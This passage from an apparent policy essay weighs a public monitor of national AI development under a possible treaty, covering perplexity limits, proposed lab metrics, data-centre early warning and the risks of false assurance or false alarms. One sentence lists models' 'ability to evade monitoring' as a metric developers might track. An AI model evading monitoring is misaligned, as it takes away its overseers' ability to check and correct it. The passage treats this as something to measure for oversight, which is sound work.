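Ivanov roughly estimates how much progress a limit on perplexity would miss. Among open-weight models with the same perplexity, ability rose 52 percent as fast as among the best open-weight models overall, with a likely range of 35 to 75 percent. If closed models behaved the same way, which is far from certain, the limit could at most halve the speed of progress.

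Kaplan's alternatives would help an outside monitor only a little. He wants developers to track the overall ability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research, according to 凤凰网. Outsiders can measure a model's overall ability once a company releases it, but the research speedup depends on what happens inside the company. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gave figures on how much of its research AI does, how well people oversee its AI agents and how it divides its computing power. The company plans to let embedded evaluators check such figures. A state outside a treaty would have to invite evaluators in before they could check similar figures there.

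These metrics may still be better than a cap on buildings for companies that agree to take part, but they are unsuitable for monitoring a government that does not.

### Reasons to build a monitor anyway

A monitor could start before any treaty exists. Scher and colleagues want governments to gather information about one another's chips in advance, and they argue that tracking will become harder as chips spread. They think large secret government sites probably don't exist today. If a monitor published a list of sites with dates and images, inspectors could later compare it with a state's first declaration. If the state declared 20 sites and the list already had 24, inspectors could ask about the sites missing from the declaration.

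A poor first estimate can also mislead people for years, as the Landmine Monitor's estimate of China's mines did. An AI monitor could reduce this risk by publishing a range for every country, naming the source of each figure and marking old figures as out of date. Some risk would remain, because a closed government might never provide a better number.

A monitor could also give early warning. If a state outside the treaty started building several very large data centres at once, the monitor could report it well before the first training run finished. The warning would be ambiguous, since the same buildings can serve ordinary customers, but it would give other governments time to ask questions. There would be no such warning of a training run small enough to fit in an existing building.

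Small states may have the most to gain from a public record. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would receive all of the technical body's information, but other parties would have no such guarantee, even though the coalition might ask them to support sanctions against a non-party. A public record would let officials from a country with no spy satellites examine the images and calculations themselves instead of having to trust American or Chinese claims. They could also cite the record when a large power exaggerated.

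The record would cover some countries more fully than others. The United States would look more active than a country that published nothing, just as it does in the record of cluster munition transfers. Small states would need to know how much of each country's AI development the monitor could see, so a coverage figure next to each national total would be more useful to them than a ranking.

### The case against

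The most serious objection is that a monitor could describe large, open projects in detail but would be least reliable at detecting small secret ones, where reliability matters most. Governments under pressure to relax might treat a lack of findings as evidence of restraint. A "compliant" rating like Kazakhstan's for 2025 would be more dangerous for AI, because a reader could easily take it as assurance that no prohibited training had happened.

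The monitor could partly address this by replacing such ratings with a report that it had found no sign of a run above a certain size and would probably have missed anything smaller. For the country with a million chips, that would be an honest and useful statement about the largest runs. But it would not help a government that accepted the reasoning behind the 10²⁴ limit, because the runs that government feared most could be far smaller than the monitor could detect.

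False alarms could be just as harmful. When campaigners overestimated how many landmines China had, no one attacked China over it. But under the draft agreement, credible evidence of prohibited AI work could eventually justify sabotage or military action, even against a non-party. A monitor that mistook an ordinary data centre for a secret project might strengthen the case for an attack that could kill people working there.

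A government would presumably check its own intelligence before attacking. The draft also calls for sanctions and other pressure first, except in emergencies. Public evidence might prevent a mistake, for example if independent researchers could show that a suspected secret site was an aluminium smelter. But a government that had already decided to act could quote the monitor's suspicions and leave out its doubts. To limit that risk, the monitor would need stronger evidence to accuse a state of secret training than to report a new building, and it should ask that state for an explanation before publishing.
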